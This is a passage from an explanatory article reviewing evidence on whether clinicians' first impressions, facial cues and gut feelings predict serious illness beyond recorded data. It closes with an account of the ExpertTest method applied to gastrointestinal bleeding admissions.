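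In a 2015 study with one of the more original designs, Jeffrey Kline and colleagues filmed the faces of 50 emergency patients as they looked at a visual stimulus. Patients whose scans turned out to show serious heart or lung disease had less varied expressions, and in particular showed less surprise. The method resembles what Dworkin did with the patient who denied taking cocaine, because the sign appears only when somebody provokes it, but Kline used a picture, which any screen can show. A muted reaction can have other causes, such as exhaustion, fear or a strong painkiller, and 50 patients are too few to separate them.

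In an even smaller study from 1999, Dalton and colleagues filmed 28 patients with chest pain. Heart attacks were associated with a lowered brow, pressed lips, parted lips and a head turned to the left. Some of these associations are likely to be coincidences, because there were so few patients and so many possible movements. The head turn may instead reflect where the nurse was standing.

For *What faces reveal* (2018), Madrigal-Garcia, Rodrigues and colleagues filmed 34 patients at risk of deterioration on the general wards of a London hospital, for five minutes each. A psychologist who did not know their outcomes coded every facial movement using a standard system. Patients with closed eyes, lowered mouth corners and parted lips had eight times the risk of admission to intensive care. Those with closed eyes, lowered mouth corners and a head turned to one side had 18 times the risk. If a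 patient had all of these signs, with the head turned left, admission was certain.

The result described as "certain" is based on only four people, the 11.7% of the 34 patients who turned their heads to the left. A model that combined the three patterns with Britain's National Early Warning Score had an AUC of 0.71. Without the score's AUC on its own, we can't tell how much the faces contributed. The 0.71 is also likely to be too high, because a model with four inputs can fit 34 patients partly by luck.

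Using admission to intensive care as the outcome is also a problem, because the doctors who decided on admission could see the patients' faces. If a slack, half-conscious look makes a doctor more likely to admit someone, the face will predict admission whether or not it gives any further information about the disease. People also have closed eyes and parted lips when they are asleep. A nurse can check whether a patient is asleep by saying their name, which the psychologist watching the video could not do.

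Madrigal-Garcia's group later reanalysed the same 34 patients and found that those who went to intensive care had made fewer facial expressions per minute, but more diverse ones. *Applied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of computer vision in hospitals, gives the AUC as 0.81. The review presents the original study as an application of computer vision, but a psychologist did the coding, so the study shows at most that the information is in the video. The findings also seem to conflict with Kline's, in which sicker patients had less varied faces. Kline measured reactions to a stimulus and Madrigal-Garcia measured faces at rest, so both results could be right, or either could be noise.

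### Eyes and colour in intensive care

*Facial appearance associates with longitudinal multi-organ failure* (Cox, van Bussel and colleagues, 2024) covered more patients than Kline, Dalton or Madrigal-Garcia had filmed. Students visited 228 people within three hours of their emergency admission to a Dutch intensive care unit. Without access to the records, they matched each face to a simple drawing that showed how open the eyes were and whether the skin was pale, normal or flushed. Every day for up to a week, other students calculated each patient's SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs.

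In the main result, the SOFA score was 0.7 points higher for each step from open eyes towards closed ones, though the individual steps do not fit this pattern neatly.

| Eyes at admission | Extra SOFA points compared with open eyes (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Half-open | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.8) |
| Slit | 1.3 (0.4 to 2.3) |
| Closed, not on a ventilator | 0.9 (−0.02 to 1.8) |
| Closed, on a ventilator | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) |

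The last row accounts for much of the trend, and it isn't really a facial cue. Almost half the patients were on ventilators. Such patients are often sedated, and only people who need help with breathing can get the SOFA score's highest marks for lung failure. Every hospital also records who is on a ventilator. Among the other patients, those with narrowed eyes had higher scores than those with open eyes, but those with fully closed eyes scored no higher than those with narrowed eyes. There may be a real signal here, but it is smaller than 0.7 points per step.

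Skin colour on its own was not related to organ failure. Pale patients' organ failure scores averaged 0.1 points higher than those of patients with normal colour, and flushed patients' scores averaged 0.1 points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Among patients whose eyes were half-open or closed, flushed skin was associated with a lower score, and Cox and colleagues suggest that flushing may indicate a healthy response to infection.

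Pallor was one of the clearest signs of endotoxin but failed in intensive care, perhaps because the raters' tasks differed. Axelsson's raters had to tell a mildly ill person from a well one. Everyone in intensive care is very ill, so pallor would have to distinguish degrees of severe illness, and it could be useless for that even if it helps separate the mildly ill from the well. The students were also judging strangers whose normal colour they didn't know, and nobody measured how well they agreed with one another.

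### Skin tone

Another possible reason is that some patients had dark skin. Pallor and redness depend on how much blood shows through the skin, so more pigment makes them harder to see. Cox and colleagues designed their drawings to suit any complexion, but acknowledge that students may have found colour harder to judge on darker skin and that this could have hidden a real association. They could not check this because Dutch hospitals do not register ethnicity.

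The other studies also included few people known to have darker skin. All of Axelsson's volunteers were white. Of the 13 studies in Cramer's review, one included people of mixed ethnicity, and the others either had only white participants or did not report ethnicity. Leung's donors were more diverse, but two Black donors and two of mixed Black and white descent are too few for a comparison. None of these studies measured whether observers were less accurate with darker-skinned patients. The concern that they may be is based on how pigment works and on the lack of evidence, and the size of any difference is unknown.

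The difficulty of seeing signs of illness on darker skin matters most when the clinician sees nothing wrong. In the Bayes example, half the people with the disease looked ill, and a patient who looked well had a 4% chance of having it. Suppose the visible sign is pallor, and clinicians see it in only a fifth of darker-skinned people with the disease. A darker-skinned patient who doesn't look pale then has about a 6.4% chance of having it. A clinician who is equally reassured by both patients will underestimate the second one's risk by more than a third, and probably won't notice, because both patients look well to them.

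Drooping eyelids and mouth corners don't depend on pigment, so they might be equally useful signs of illness in everyone, whatever their skin tone. That would be easy to test with a more varied set of photographs.

### Whether clinicians are better at it

Almost all the accuracy figures for faces come from untrained people. In 2018, the Sun Journal named a comparison of doctors with untrained raters as the next step, and it would still be valuable. In Cox's study, the people at the bedside were students. In the studies where qualified staff judged patients, such as those of nurses' worry and Visser's study of clinical impressions in an emergency department, staff could also use everything else they saw, heard and knew, so the results can't show how well they judged from the face alone.

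Clinicians might be better at recognising sick faces than people without medical training, since they see thousands of ill people and often find out what happened to them. In Karelaia and Hogarth's pooled results, experts also had more valid judgement beyond the linear model than novices did. But recognising a sick face may be an ordinary human ability that medical training adds little to, since raters with no medical training and little contact with Western faces could do it.

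The photographs also test whether people can tell a sick face from a healthy one, which a ward nurse seldom has to do. Most people on a ward look ill, and the nurse has to spot the one who looks worse than they did that morning. Cramer and colleagues note that most existing evidence shows faces at a single moment, though deterioration is often gradual. A nurse can compare a patient's face with how it looked earlier in the shift, but the 62 people who looked at Axelsson's photographs saw each one for five seconds.

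## Bedside studies of first impressions and gut feelings

Clinicians at the bedside can observe much more than a photograph shows. *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* lists what an experienced clinician notices within seconds of meeting an emergency patient: the colour of the face, the position of the body, whether the patient can walk, where a hand is resting, a change in the voice, a smell of urine or alcohol. Researchers assess the accuracy of these impressions by asking clinicians to write them down early, usually before test results arrive, and later checking what was wrong with the patient.

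### Sepsis and infection in emergency departments

*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) covers 2,484 encounters between critically ill patients and 59 senior emergency physicians at one city teaching hospital. The researchers excluded trauma patients, transfers and anyone whose diagnosis was obvious. Fifteen minutes after the patient arrived, the physician marked a line from 0 to 100 to show how strongly they suspected sepsis. Of the patients, 275 (11%) had an explicit discharge diagnosis of sepsis.

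The physicians' marks had an AUC of 0.90. Four standard scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs and blood results, had AUCs of 0.66 or 0.67 on the data available at 15 minutes. A regression model built from the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.84. Using data from the first 60 minutes made no meaningful difference.

The weak point of these studies is the outcome, because the physician's suspicion can influence the diagnosis used to test it. A physician who suspects sepsis orders cultures, starts antibiotics and mentions sepsis in the notes, which colleagues read when they later settle the discharge diagnosis. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the physician suspects it in 70 of them and in 90 of the other 900. Sensitivity is 70%, specificity is 90%, and the AUC of this yes-or-no judgement is 0.80. Now suppose the hospital never diagnoses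 10 of the 30 septic patients the physician missed, and wrongly records sepsis in 20 of the 90 the physician suspected by mistake. Against the recorded diagnoses, sensitivity rises to 82%, specificity to 92% and the AUC to 0.87.

In the example, the AUC has risen by 0.07 although the physician is no better than before. That rise is larger than the gap between the real physicians and the regression model. The size of the effect in the real study is unknown. It would have to be very large to explain the gap between 0.90 and 0.67, so the physicians almost certainly beat the standard scores, but it is less certain that they beat the regression model.

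Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, took more care over the diagnosis. They studied 444 adults who came to the University Hospital Basel with signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. After briefly looking at the patient, the senior doctor on duty rated the probability of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10. For 201 patients, a laboratory test found a microbe that matched the clinical diagnosis. For the rest, specialists who didn't know the doctor's rating reviewed the chart. The median rating was 8.2 for patients with bacterial infections and 2.3 for those with viral ones.

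The doctors also said whether they thought the patient had more than a 50% chance of dying within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs, which Espejo and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

| Predictor | Bacterial infection | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's impression | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) | 0.76 | not reported |
| White blood cell count | 0.73 | not reported |
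| National Early Warning Score (NEWS) | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Triage category | 0.63 | 0.82 |

NEWS is a weak comparison for identifying bacterial infection because it measures how ill someone is, and viruses also make people very ill. C-reactive protein is a fairer comparison, and the doctors did clearly better than it. Restricting the analysis to the most certain diagnoses gave comparable results, so the doctors' influence on the diagnostic label is less of a worry here than in the sepsis study.

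Besides the patients' appearance, the doctors knew the history that the triage nurse had taken, and Espejo and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to hide the vital signs from them. Of the 252 bacterial infections, 76 were in the urinary tract, while none of the viral infections were. A patient's report of burning when urinating therefore strongly suggests a bacterial infection, and a symptom checker could use that information too. Because the 0.87 reflects history, vital signs and appearance together, it can't show how much of the doctors' lead came from U, the unrecorded information.

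The doctors did much worse at predicting death. They expected 82 patients to die, of whom 16 did, and they missed 12 other deaths, for a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 83%. A yes-or-no prediction with those figures has an AUC of only 0.70 on its own, so the rest of the 0.84 presumably comes from the adjustment for age and sex. The odds ratio for death after a "yes" fell from 6.7 to 3.4 when Espejo and colleagues made that adjustment, so the doctors' predictions partly reflected the patients' age.

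The impression's large lead over NEWS disappeared when the outcome was death, which doesn't depend on what a doctor writes in the notes. We would expect this if doctors' beliefs had inflated the diagnostic results, but there are also explanations that don't involve bias. NEWS was designed to find patients in danger, and a question with only two answers leaves out most of what a doctor thinks about a patient's chances. With only 29 deaths in the whole study, small differences in AUC also mean little.

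### What goes into the rating

Visser, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Features of Clinical Judgment to Improve Assessment of Disease Severity*, tried to identify what clinicians' impressions of a patient are based on. Seven specialists imagined a patient with suspected sepsis arriving in the department and listed whatever would give them a good or bad feeling, which led to a 46-item questionnaire. Doctors and nurses in Groningen then rated 517 emergency patients from 1 (not ill) to 10 (extremely ill) and ticked the items that had contributed to each rating.

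Ratings were about one point higher when raters ticked worrying findings from the physical examination, 0.9 higher when they ticked a dry mouth or other dry mucous membranes, and 0.7 higher when they ticked the look in the patient's eyes. Ratings were 0.6 lower when raters ticked the family's behaviour and 0.4 lower when they ticked the patient's own view of how ill they were. Raters ticked the eyes for 64% of patients, which fits the prominence of eyes in the studies of sick faces. But Polanyi would have doubted that people can reliably say which details they relied on.

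The ticked items explained 19% of the variation in ratings, and adding age, triage category and vital signs raised this to about 40%. In the lens model, that corresponds to an Rs of about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for Goldberg's typical psychologist. But Goldberg modelled each psychologist separately, while Visser and colleagues pooled many raters, so differences in strictness between raters count as unexplained variation. The other 60% could also reflect perceptions that weren't on the list, or noise.

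The rating was certainly not all noise, since each extra point multiplied the odds of admission to intensive care by 1.67 and the odds of death within 28 days by 1.33. But raters ticked the result of an arterial blood test for 52% of patients. A "clinical impression" that includes a laboratory result is based on more than the patient's appearance, so a study that used these ratings to measure what machines can't record would overestimate it.

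*Emergency department patients with weakness or fatigue* mentions a study in which phlebotomists, whose job is to draw blood, rated how ill patients were. Their ratings predicted death better than the formal Danish triage system. If that holds up, people can spot someone who is dangerously ill without much ability to diagnose them. This would agree with the experiments in which untrained people recognised sick faces.

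### Alarm and reassurance in general practice

Unlike emergency departments, GPs mostly see patients who will be fine. In focus groups run by Stolper and colleagues, GPs described gut feelings as a sense that things fit or didn't fit. They compared the patient with what they expected of the disease or the person, and felt alarm when the two didn't match. Some felt it physically, as a faster heartbeat or a tingling in the spine. One GP said that anger at a patient stopped the gut feeling from working.

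Another GP had referred a man with a tight chest who turned out to be having a heart attack, although he seemed very well and had almost none of the usual signs. The GP said it wouldn't matter now if the next four patients referred had nothing wrong with them, which amounts to accepting a positive predictive value of one in five. A colleague referred patients whenever either reasoning or gut feeling suggested that something was wrong. That policy catches more ill people than either would alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

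Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners’ Gut Feelings*, measured how often a GP's sense of alarm is right. 155 Spanish GPs filled in a short questionnaire after each consultation about a new problem, covering 1,487 adults. They felt reassured in 75% of consultations and alarmed in 22%. Of the 1,385 patients the researchers could follow, 64 were newly diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months. Alarm had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 79% for these diseases. Of the patients GPs had felt alarmed about, 12% had a serious disease, compared with 2.5% of those they had felt reassured about.

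GPs who enjoyed analytical thinking felt alarm more often, but how much GPs trusted their intuition made no difference. Gut feelings therefore don't seem to be a substitute for thinking.

The alarm also kept its predictive value when Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, the type and length of the visit, and symptoms that can indicate cancer, with the odds ratio falling only from 5.6 to 5.3. This only weakly suggests that GPs sense something beyond the recorded inputs, because those inputs were very limited. The adjustment used a single yes or no for whether the patient had any symptom on a list that included cough and constipation, and 60% of patients had at least one. It did not include examination findings, vital signs or blood tests.

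GPs also investigated more when they were alarmed. Over the next six months, 62% of the patients who had alarmed them had laboratory tests, compared with 41% of the others, and 52% were referred to a specialist clinic, compared with 32%. A disease that nobody looks for may go undiagnosed, which would make reassurance look more accurate than it was.

### Sick children, and two studies that disagree

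*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,890 children in Flanders who had seen a GP or community paediatrician for an acute illness. At the end of each visit, the doctor recorded two judgements. The "clinical impression" was whether the illness seemed serious on the basis of the history, observation and examination. The "gut feeling" was an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why.

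Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six (33.3%) and 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%), giving a likelihood ratio of 25.5 (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82). Acting on the feeling might have caught two missed cases, with 44 false alarms, which seems worthwhile if acting means a second opinion or another look the next day. It would not have made the other children much safer, since four of the six missed cases were among them.

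A likelihood ratio of 25 would be exceptional for any bedside sign, but this one depends on two children. Referrals may also have influenced it, because doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and hospital tests can find infections that would otherwise have cleared up unnoticed. Van den Bruel and colleagues point out that gut feeling performed about as well among children who did not seem seriously ill at first and whom doctors had not initially referred.

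The odds that a doctor had a gut feeling were 36 times higher when parents said that the illness was different from earlier ones. The researchers had told the doctors that gut feelings might come from an unusually anxious mother, which accounts for some of this association. Still, parental concern is easy to record. A receptionist could ask "Is this different from other times your child has been ill?" and enter the answer in a fixed field, which would move parental concern from U to X.

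Doctors didn't always act on a gut feeling that something was wrong. One doctor had this feeling about a three-year-old who had been ill for five hours, with a temperature of 38.8°C. The child was irritable and inconsolable, cried in an unusual way and did not laugh. The doctor put the illness down to a virus and did not refer the child, who had pneumonia. Doctors had a gut feeling about four of the nine seriously ill children they did not refer at the first visit. Carter, Roland and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, call for a mandate to attend to such feelings.

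Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children who had seen a GP or nurse practitioner in England with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. Of those children, 1.8% went into hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest, an odds ratio of 2.47. After adjustment for the child's age, asthma, vomiting, temperature and other recorded findings, the odds ratio fell to 1.11, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Gut feeling was not clearly linked to return visits for a worsening illness, even before adjustment.

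The two studies differ so much partly because the clinicians seem to have meant different things by "gut feeling". Turnbull and colleagues suspect that theirs often used the term for any significant illness. When they counted only gut feelings about children who seemed mildly ill, the proportion fell to 3%, close to the Belgian figure, but the odds ratio for admission was then 1.26 (confidence interval 0.38 to 4.13). The top of that interval is well below 7.9, the bottom of the Belgian interval, so neither the definition nor chance is likely to explain the whole difference.

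The illnesses and outcomes also differed. All the English children had a cough, and in the Belgian study clinicians were less likely to have a gut feeling about children with a cough. The Belgian outcome was a serious infection supported by tests, such as pneumonia on an X-ray or bacteria in the blood. The English outcome was any hospital admission for a respiratory infection. Pneumonia accounted for 1% of these admissions, and most of the others were for conditions such as bronchiolitis, viral wheeze and croup. Children with bronchiolitis are typically admitted because they are struggling to breathe, which a clinician can hear through a stethoscope and see in the skin drawing in between the ribs, so a gut feeling can add little to the examination findings. Early meningitis or sepsis can be much harder to detect on examination.

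For decision-support systems, the results adjusted for other findings matter most. Van den Bruel's ratio of 25.5 shows that gut feeling helped when the doctor's overall verdict was reassuring, but not that it would still help if a formula already included every individual finding. Turnbull's adjusted figure comes much closer to testing that. Adjusting for wheeze and drawn-in skin was enough to weaken the link between gut feeling and admission until it was no longer statistically significant. A model based on recorded findings could also predict, with an AUC of 0.82, which children would give the clinician a gut feeling. In coughing children, then, a gut feeling seems to be largely a summary of an ordinary examination.

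Those findings were available because the study's form prompted clinicians to record them. A GP's routine notes may mention wheeze only in free text, or not at all, so a gut feeling that added nothing to Turnbull's form might still provide useful information to a system trained on codes. The result also doesn't rule out a real effect. The adjusted odds ratio for admission within a week was 1.62, with an interval from 0.83 to 3.14, and the whole study had only 78 admissions. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children about whom they had a gut feeling and 26% of the others. If the drugs had kept some children out of hospital, the feeling would look less accurate than it was, though Turnbull and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that antibiotics make little difference to admissions.

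A smaller study from Latvia falls between the two. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, enrolled 162 children with fever at a hospital emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Gut feeling had a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 84% and a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Urbane and colleagues call this ratio not significant, but its confidence interval (1.9 to 5.1) excludes 1, so the feeling was somewhat informative. It also had little to do with hidden cues, since in 21 of the 23 infected children who prompted a gut feeling, the doctor had also ticked a standard warning sign such as drowsiness or fast breathing.

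Doctors' sense of reassurance was a better guide than their sense of alarm. They felt sure that 46 children had a harmless illness and were wrong about two. Among the other children, 38% had a serious infection. This suggests that researchers have neglected the more useful half of Stolper's definition, although two errors are too few for a precise estimate.

Parental concern, which was prominent in Belgium, was nearly useless in Riga, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Most parents who brought a feverish child to a hospital thought the illness was different from earlier ones, whether or not it was serious. Some parents answered up to 48 hours after arriving, when they may already have known the diagnosis.

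### Suspected cancer

Studies have fairly consistently linked GPs' gut feelings to cancer diagnoses. The review by Friedemann Smith and colleagues pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.2 times higher when the GP had recorded a gut feeling. Results varied considerably, almost entirely because of one Danish study with an odds ratio of 1.9. Its patients were already on a referral pathway for possible cancer, so a gut feeling did less to distinguish between them. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio was 5.4.

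The counts behind the ratio are less encouraging. In the other three studies, GPs had a gut feeling about 2,868 patients, of whom 130 (4.5%) had cancer. Another 111 cancers occurred among the 13,283 patients who had prompted no such feeling. GPs therefore sensed just over half of the cancers, and they had more than 20 false alarms for each cancer they sensed.

These odds ratios come from raw counts and are not adjusted for symptoms. Weight loss, which can be recorded, was one of the most common reasons for a gut feeling about cancer. The extra testing seen in Spain is a problem here too. In a Norwegian study in the review, doctors investigated 89.5% of the patients who gave them a gut feeling about cancer and 30.6% of those who did not. Slow-growing cancers in the second group could have gone unnoticed until after the study ended.

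Doctors' gut feelings may become more accurate with experience. In a Dutch study in the same review, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling had cancer when the GP had more than 15 years' experience, compared with 26% when the GP had less. In Riga, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, though the intervals overlapped. In Flanders, however, more experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings, and these were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that senior doctors had absorbed the same cues into their ordinary assessment. In England, by contrast, clinicians with more years in practice had more gut feelings.

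The results may be mixed partly because doctors learn only if they find out what happened to their patients. A GP eventually hears about most patients with cancer, but seldom learns which feverish children would have recovered without antibiotics. An average figure for "clinicians" may therefore not apply to an individual doctor. Espejo and colleagues could not examine this because the doctors had not consented to being studied, so their experience was not recorded.

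### Nurses' worry

Ward nurses have an advantage over emergency doctors because they see the same patient for hours. Visser and colleagues cite Douw's review for the claim that nurses can notice subtle changes in a patient, and become concerned, before the vital signs change. If so, nurses' concern would be a valuable addition to early warning scores, which depend on vital signs.

But some of Douw's 37 signs, such as fever, are already in the chart, and a warning system with lower thresholds could respond to small changes in them. A strange look in the eyes or a nurse's sense that the patient isn't the same as yesterday is more likely to add information. A worry score, such as the one Douw's group built from these signs, should be judged by how much it improves a prediction that already uses the vital signs, because a high AUC for worry alone could come entirely from nurses reading the monitor.

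The accuracy of a nurse's worry is hard to measure using the usual ward outcomes, because worry changes the patient's care. Suppose a worried nurse calls a doctor, who moves the patient to intensive care as a precaution. The worry counts as correct even if the patient would have been fine on the ward. If the doctor instead gives fluids and the patient recovers, the same worry counts as a false alarm, although it may have saved a life. The first error makes worry look more accurate than it is, the second makes it look less accurate, and the two don't necessarily cancel out.

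Doctors and nurses seem to form similar impressions of patients in emergency departments. Nurses supplied 188 of the ratings in Groningen, and Visser and colleagues report moderate to good agreement between the two professions in their earlier studies. This agreement is reassuring about the ratings, but it is weaker evidence about nurses on wards.

### Stronger rivals, and a rule that includes the doctor

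Most of the tools compared with doctors in these studies were weak. A typical score uses only a few measurements and leaves out what the patient says. When doctors outperform it, this shows that they use more information than the score does, or use it better, which is unsurprising. The regression model in the sepsis study was the strongest of these tools, and it closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between the standard scores and the physicians.

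Developers of newer models often compare them with the same easily beaten measures. In *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department*, Cantaş Türkiş and Varol (2026) used data on 1,572 patients with suspected sepsis to build models from 13 variables available at admission. They aimed to compare these models with blood markers and with SIRS, one of the scores that the physicians had beaten by 0.23. Even a model that easily beats SIRS may therefore perform worse than the doctor at the bedside.

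Abdulrahman, Abdalmagid and colleagues (2026), in *When Fever Hides Fire*, reviewed 13 studies of ways to recognise sepsis early in children, including screening tools, electronic alerts and prediction models. No approach was consistently best. Results depended heavily on how each study defined sepsis, and automated screening appeared most useful alongside a structured clinical assessment. The review also points out that children meet the criteria for sepsis only once their organs are failing, so a correct but early alert can be counted as false. A doctor's early gut feeling can be miscounted in the same way.

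A more informative test would give a current language model everything in the notes at 15 minutes and compare its estimate with the physician's. The model would have the history and vital signs, so if the physician still did better, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to a weak model. Language models have already outperformed physicians who read the same emergency notes, but those physicians had not seen the patients.

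A decision rule can also include the doctor's judgement instead of being tested against it. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe one for children in general practice that uses four criteria: the clinician's gut feeling, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child between one and two and a half years old. A child who meets any of these needs a closer look. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%.

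Suppose 10,000 children see a GP and 54 have a serious infection, which is about the rate in Flanders. The rule would flag 52 of the 54, along with about 1,290 of the others. Roughly 25 false alarms for each seriously ill child flagged is too many to send them all to hospital, but perhaps not too many to examine more thoroughly. Only about two of the 8,650 or so children the rule cleared would be seriously ill. Gut feeling alone had a sensitivity of 62% in the Flemish study, so it would have missed about 20 of the 54. The rule uses it as one of four inputs, so it doesn't have to catch every case. The doctor can enter it by ticking a box, so the software doesn't need a camera.

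## Statistical tests for information the system does not have

Suppose two patients come to an emergency department with the same age, pulse, blood pressure and test results, and a program receives no other information about them. The program's output is a function of X, its recorded inputs, so it must give both patients the same risk. A better program trained on a million more records would have to do the same. If a doctor admits one patient and sends the other home, and is consistently right across many such pairs, the doctor must be using U, the unrecorded information. One correct decision is not enough evidence of this, because a coin flip would be right half the time.

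Researchers can use this argument to test the missing-data claim without first building the best possible program. They can also use it to distinguish between the two possible sources of a positive C in the lens model, unrecorded cues and a more complex use of recorded ones. A doctor who uses only the recorded inputs will give the same answer for two patients whose inputs are identical, no matter how he or she combines them.

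Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned the argument into a statistical test. They assume that outcomes and decisions arise like this:

Y = f(X, U) + ε₁

Ŷ = g(X, U) + ε₂

Y is the patient's outcome and Ŷ is the clinician's prediction or decision. The functions f and g are unknown, and the two ε terms are random noise. The null hypothesis is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X, so that once X is known, knowing the clinician's decision doesn't help predict the outcome. For the hypothesis to be false, U has to affect both the outcome and the decision. The hypothesis still holds if U is pallor that the doctor overlooks, or an expensive watch that impresses the doctor but has no connection with the illness.

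### Less accurate but still informative

As in the lens model example, a clinician who is less accurate than an algorithm may still have useful information to add. Alur and colleagues show that this can be true even when the clinician is much less accurate. In a clinical version of their artificial example, X is a laboratory result, U is how ill the patient looks, and the severity of the illness is X + U plus noise. The algorithm predicts severity from X alone, as accurately as X allows. The clinician observes both X and U but registers each only as +1 if it is above zero and −1 if it is below. The clinician's prediction is the sum of these two values plus separate noise.

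With X spread evenly between −2 and 2, U between −1 and 1, and standard normal noise, the algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the clinician's is 2.67. Even the best rescaling of the clinician's forecasts only reduces their error to 1.92. The algorithm is much more accurate in a direct comparison, which is what most studies in Meehl's tradition made. But the clinician's forecast still contains some information about U. If we subtract the part due to X and add a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction, the error falls from 1.33 to about 1.21.

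### How ExpertTest works

The test that Alur and colleagues built is called ExpertTest. It needs only the recorded inputs, the clinicians' decisions and the outcomes.

1. Pair up patients whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors that the clinicians made on these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one meant for the other. Then count the errors again.
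4. Repeat step 3 many times.
5. Work out the share of shuffled datasets that contain fewer errors than the real one, settling ties by a coin toss. This share is the p-value.

If the clinicians were using only X and noise, which of two patients with the same X got which decision would be random. The real data would then be like one more shuffle, and unlikely to beat nearly all the others. A very small p-value therefore suggests that the clinicians knew something about these patients that X does not contain.

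When decisions and outcomes are both yes or no, most swaps change nothing. A swap matters only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two came to harm. If the doctors admitted the one who came to harm, the swap creates a missed case and a needless admission. If they admitted the other one, it removes both errors. Either way, both kinds of error change by the same amount, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed case is than a needless admission.

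### Patients with bleeding from the gut

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard aid for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine inputs: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools or has fainted during this illness. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

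The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would come to harm. Harm meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning with more bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients came to harm by this definition. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules for admitting everyone above a given score.

| Decision rule | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
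|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The rule with a cut-off of 7 is correct most often, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who come to harm, so its 79% accuracy is a weak reason to use it. A cut-off of 1 compares better with the physicians. For every 1,000 patients, it would avoid about 50 needless admissions compared with the physicians and miss about four more cases of harm. Many hospitals might accept that trade-off, and on these figures alone an administrator could reasonably question whether the physicians' judgement was useful.

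ExpertTest swapped the physicians' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients whose inputs to the score were identical. The swap would have made the physicians' record worse in 42 pairs and better in two. So in 42 of the 44 pairs where the swap made a difference, the physicians had admitted the right patient, even though the score was the same for both.

The calculation for the smallest sample, 100 pairs, can be done by hand. Five swaps would have increased the error, one would have reduced it, and the other 94 would have made no difference. Only those six pairs affect the result, and each is equally likely to be swapped or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely arrangements. In the real data, five of the six pairs are in the order that gives the lower error. One arrangement does better, with all six in that order, and six arrangements, including the real one, have five. Counting half the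 ties gives a p-value of (1 + 3)/64, or 0.0625. Alur and colleagues, who used 1,000 random shuffles instead of the exact count, report 0.061. Both values are slightly above the usual 5% threshold, so the result with 100 pairs is not statistically significant.

With 1,000 pairs, the same arithmetic gives a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion. The published figure is "<.001" only because 1,000 shuffles can't measure anything smaller.

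A tiny p-value makes it nearly certain that there was an effect, but doesn't mean the effect was large. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, swapping the decisions changed nothing, mostly because physicians admitted nearly everyone. The test also uses only yes-or-no decisions. A physician who thought one patient was probably fine and the other was about to collapse might have admitted both, and the test would treat these two opinions as the same.

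### What the physicians might have known

The test shows that U contained something useful but doesn't identify it. The 42 pairs aren't evidence of a sixth sense, because the nine inputs are very far from a full medical record. Alur and colleagues suggest that the missing information could be whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score. A physician can find this out by asking, and a form could record the answer in a tick box. The nine inputs also leave out the patient's age.

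Some of the extra information may have come from the nine measurements. The score rounds haemoglobin and urea to a few levels, so two "identical" patients can have noticeably different blood results, which the physician could read on the screen. When the researchers matched patients on the exact values, no two were identical. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps increased the error and six reduced it. This imbalance is smaller but still far too large to be chance, if the pairs were close enough for a fair comparison.

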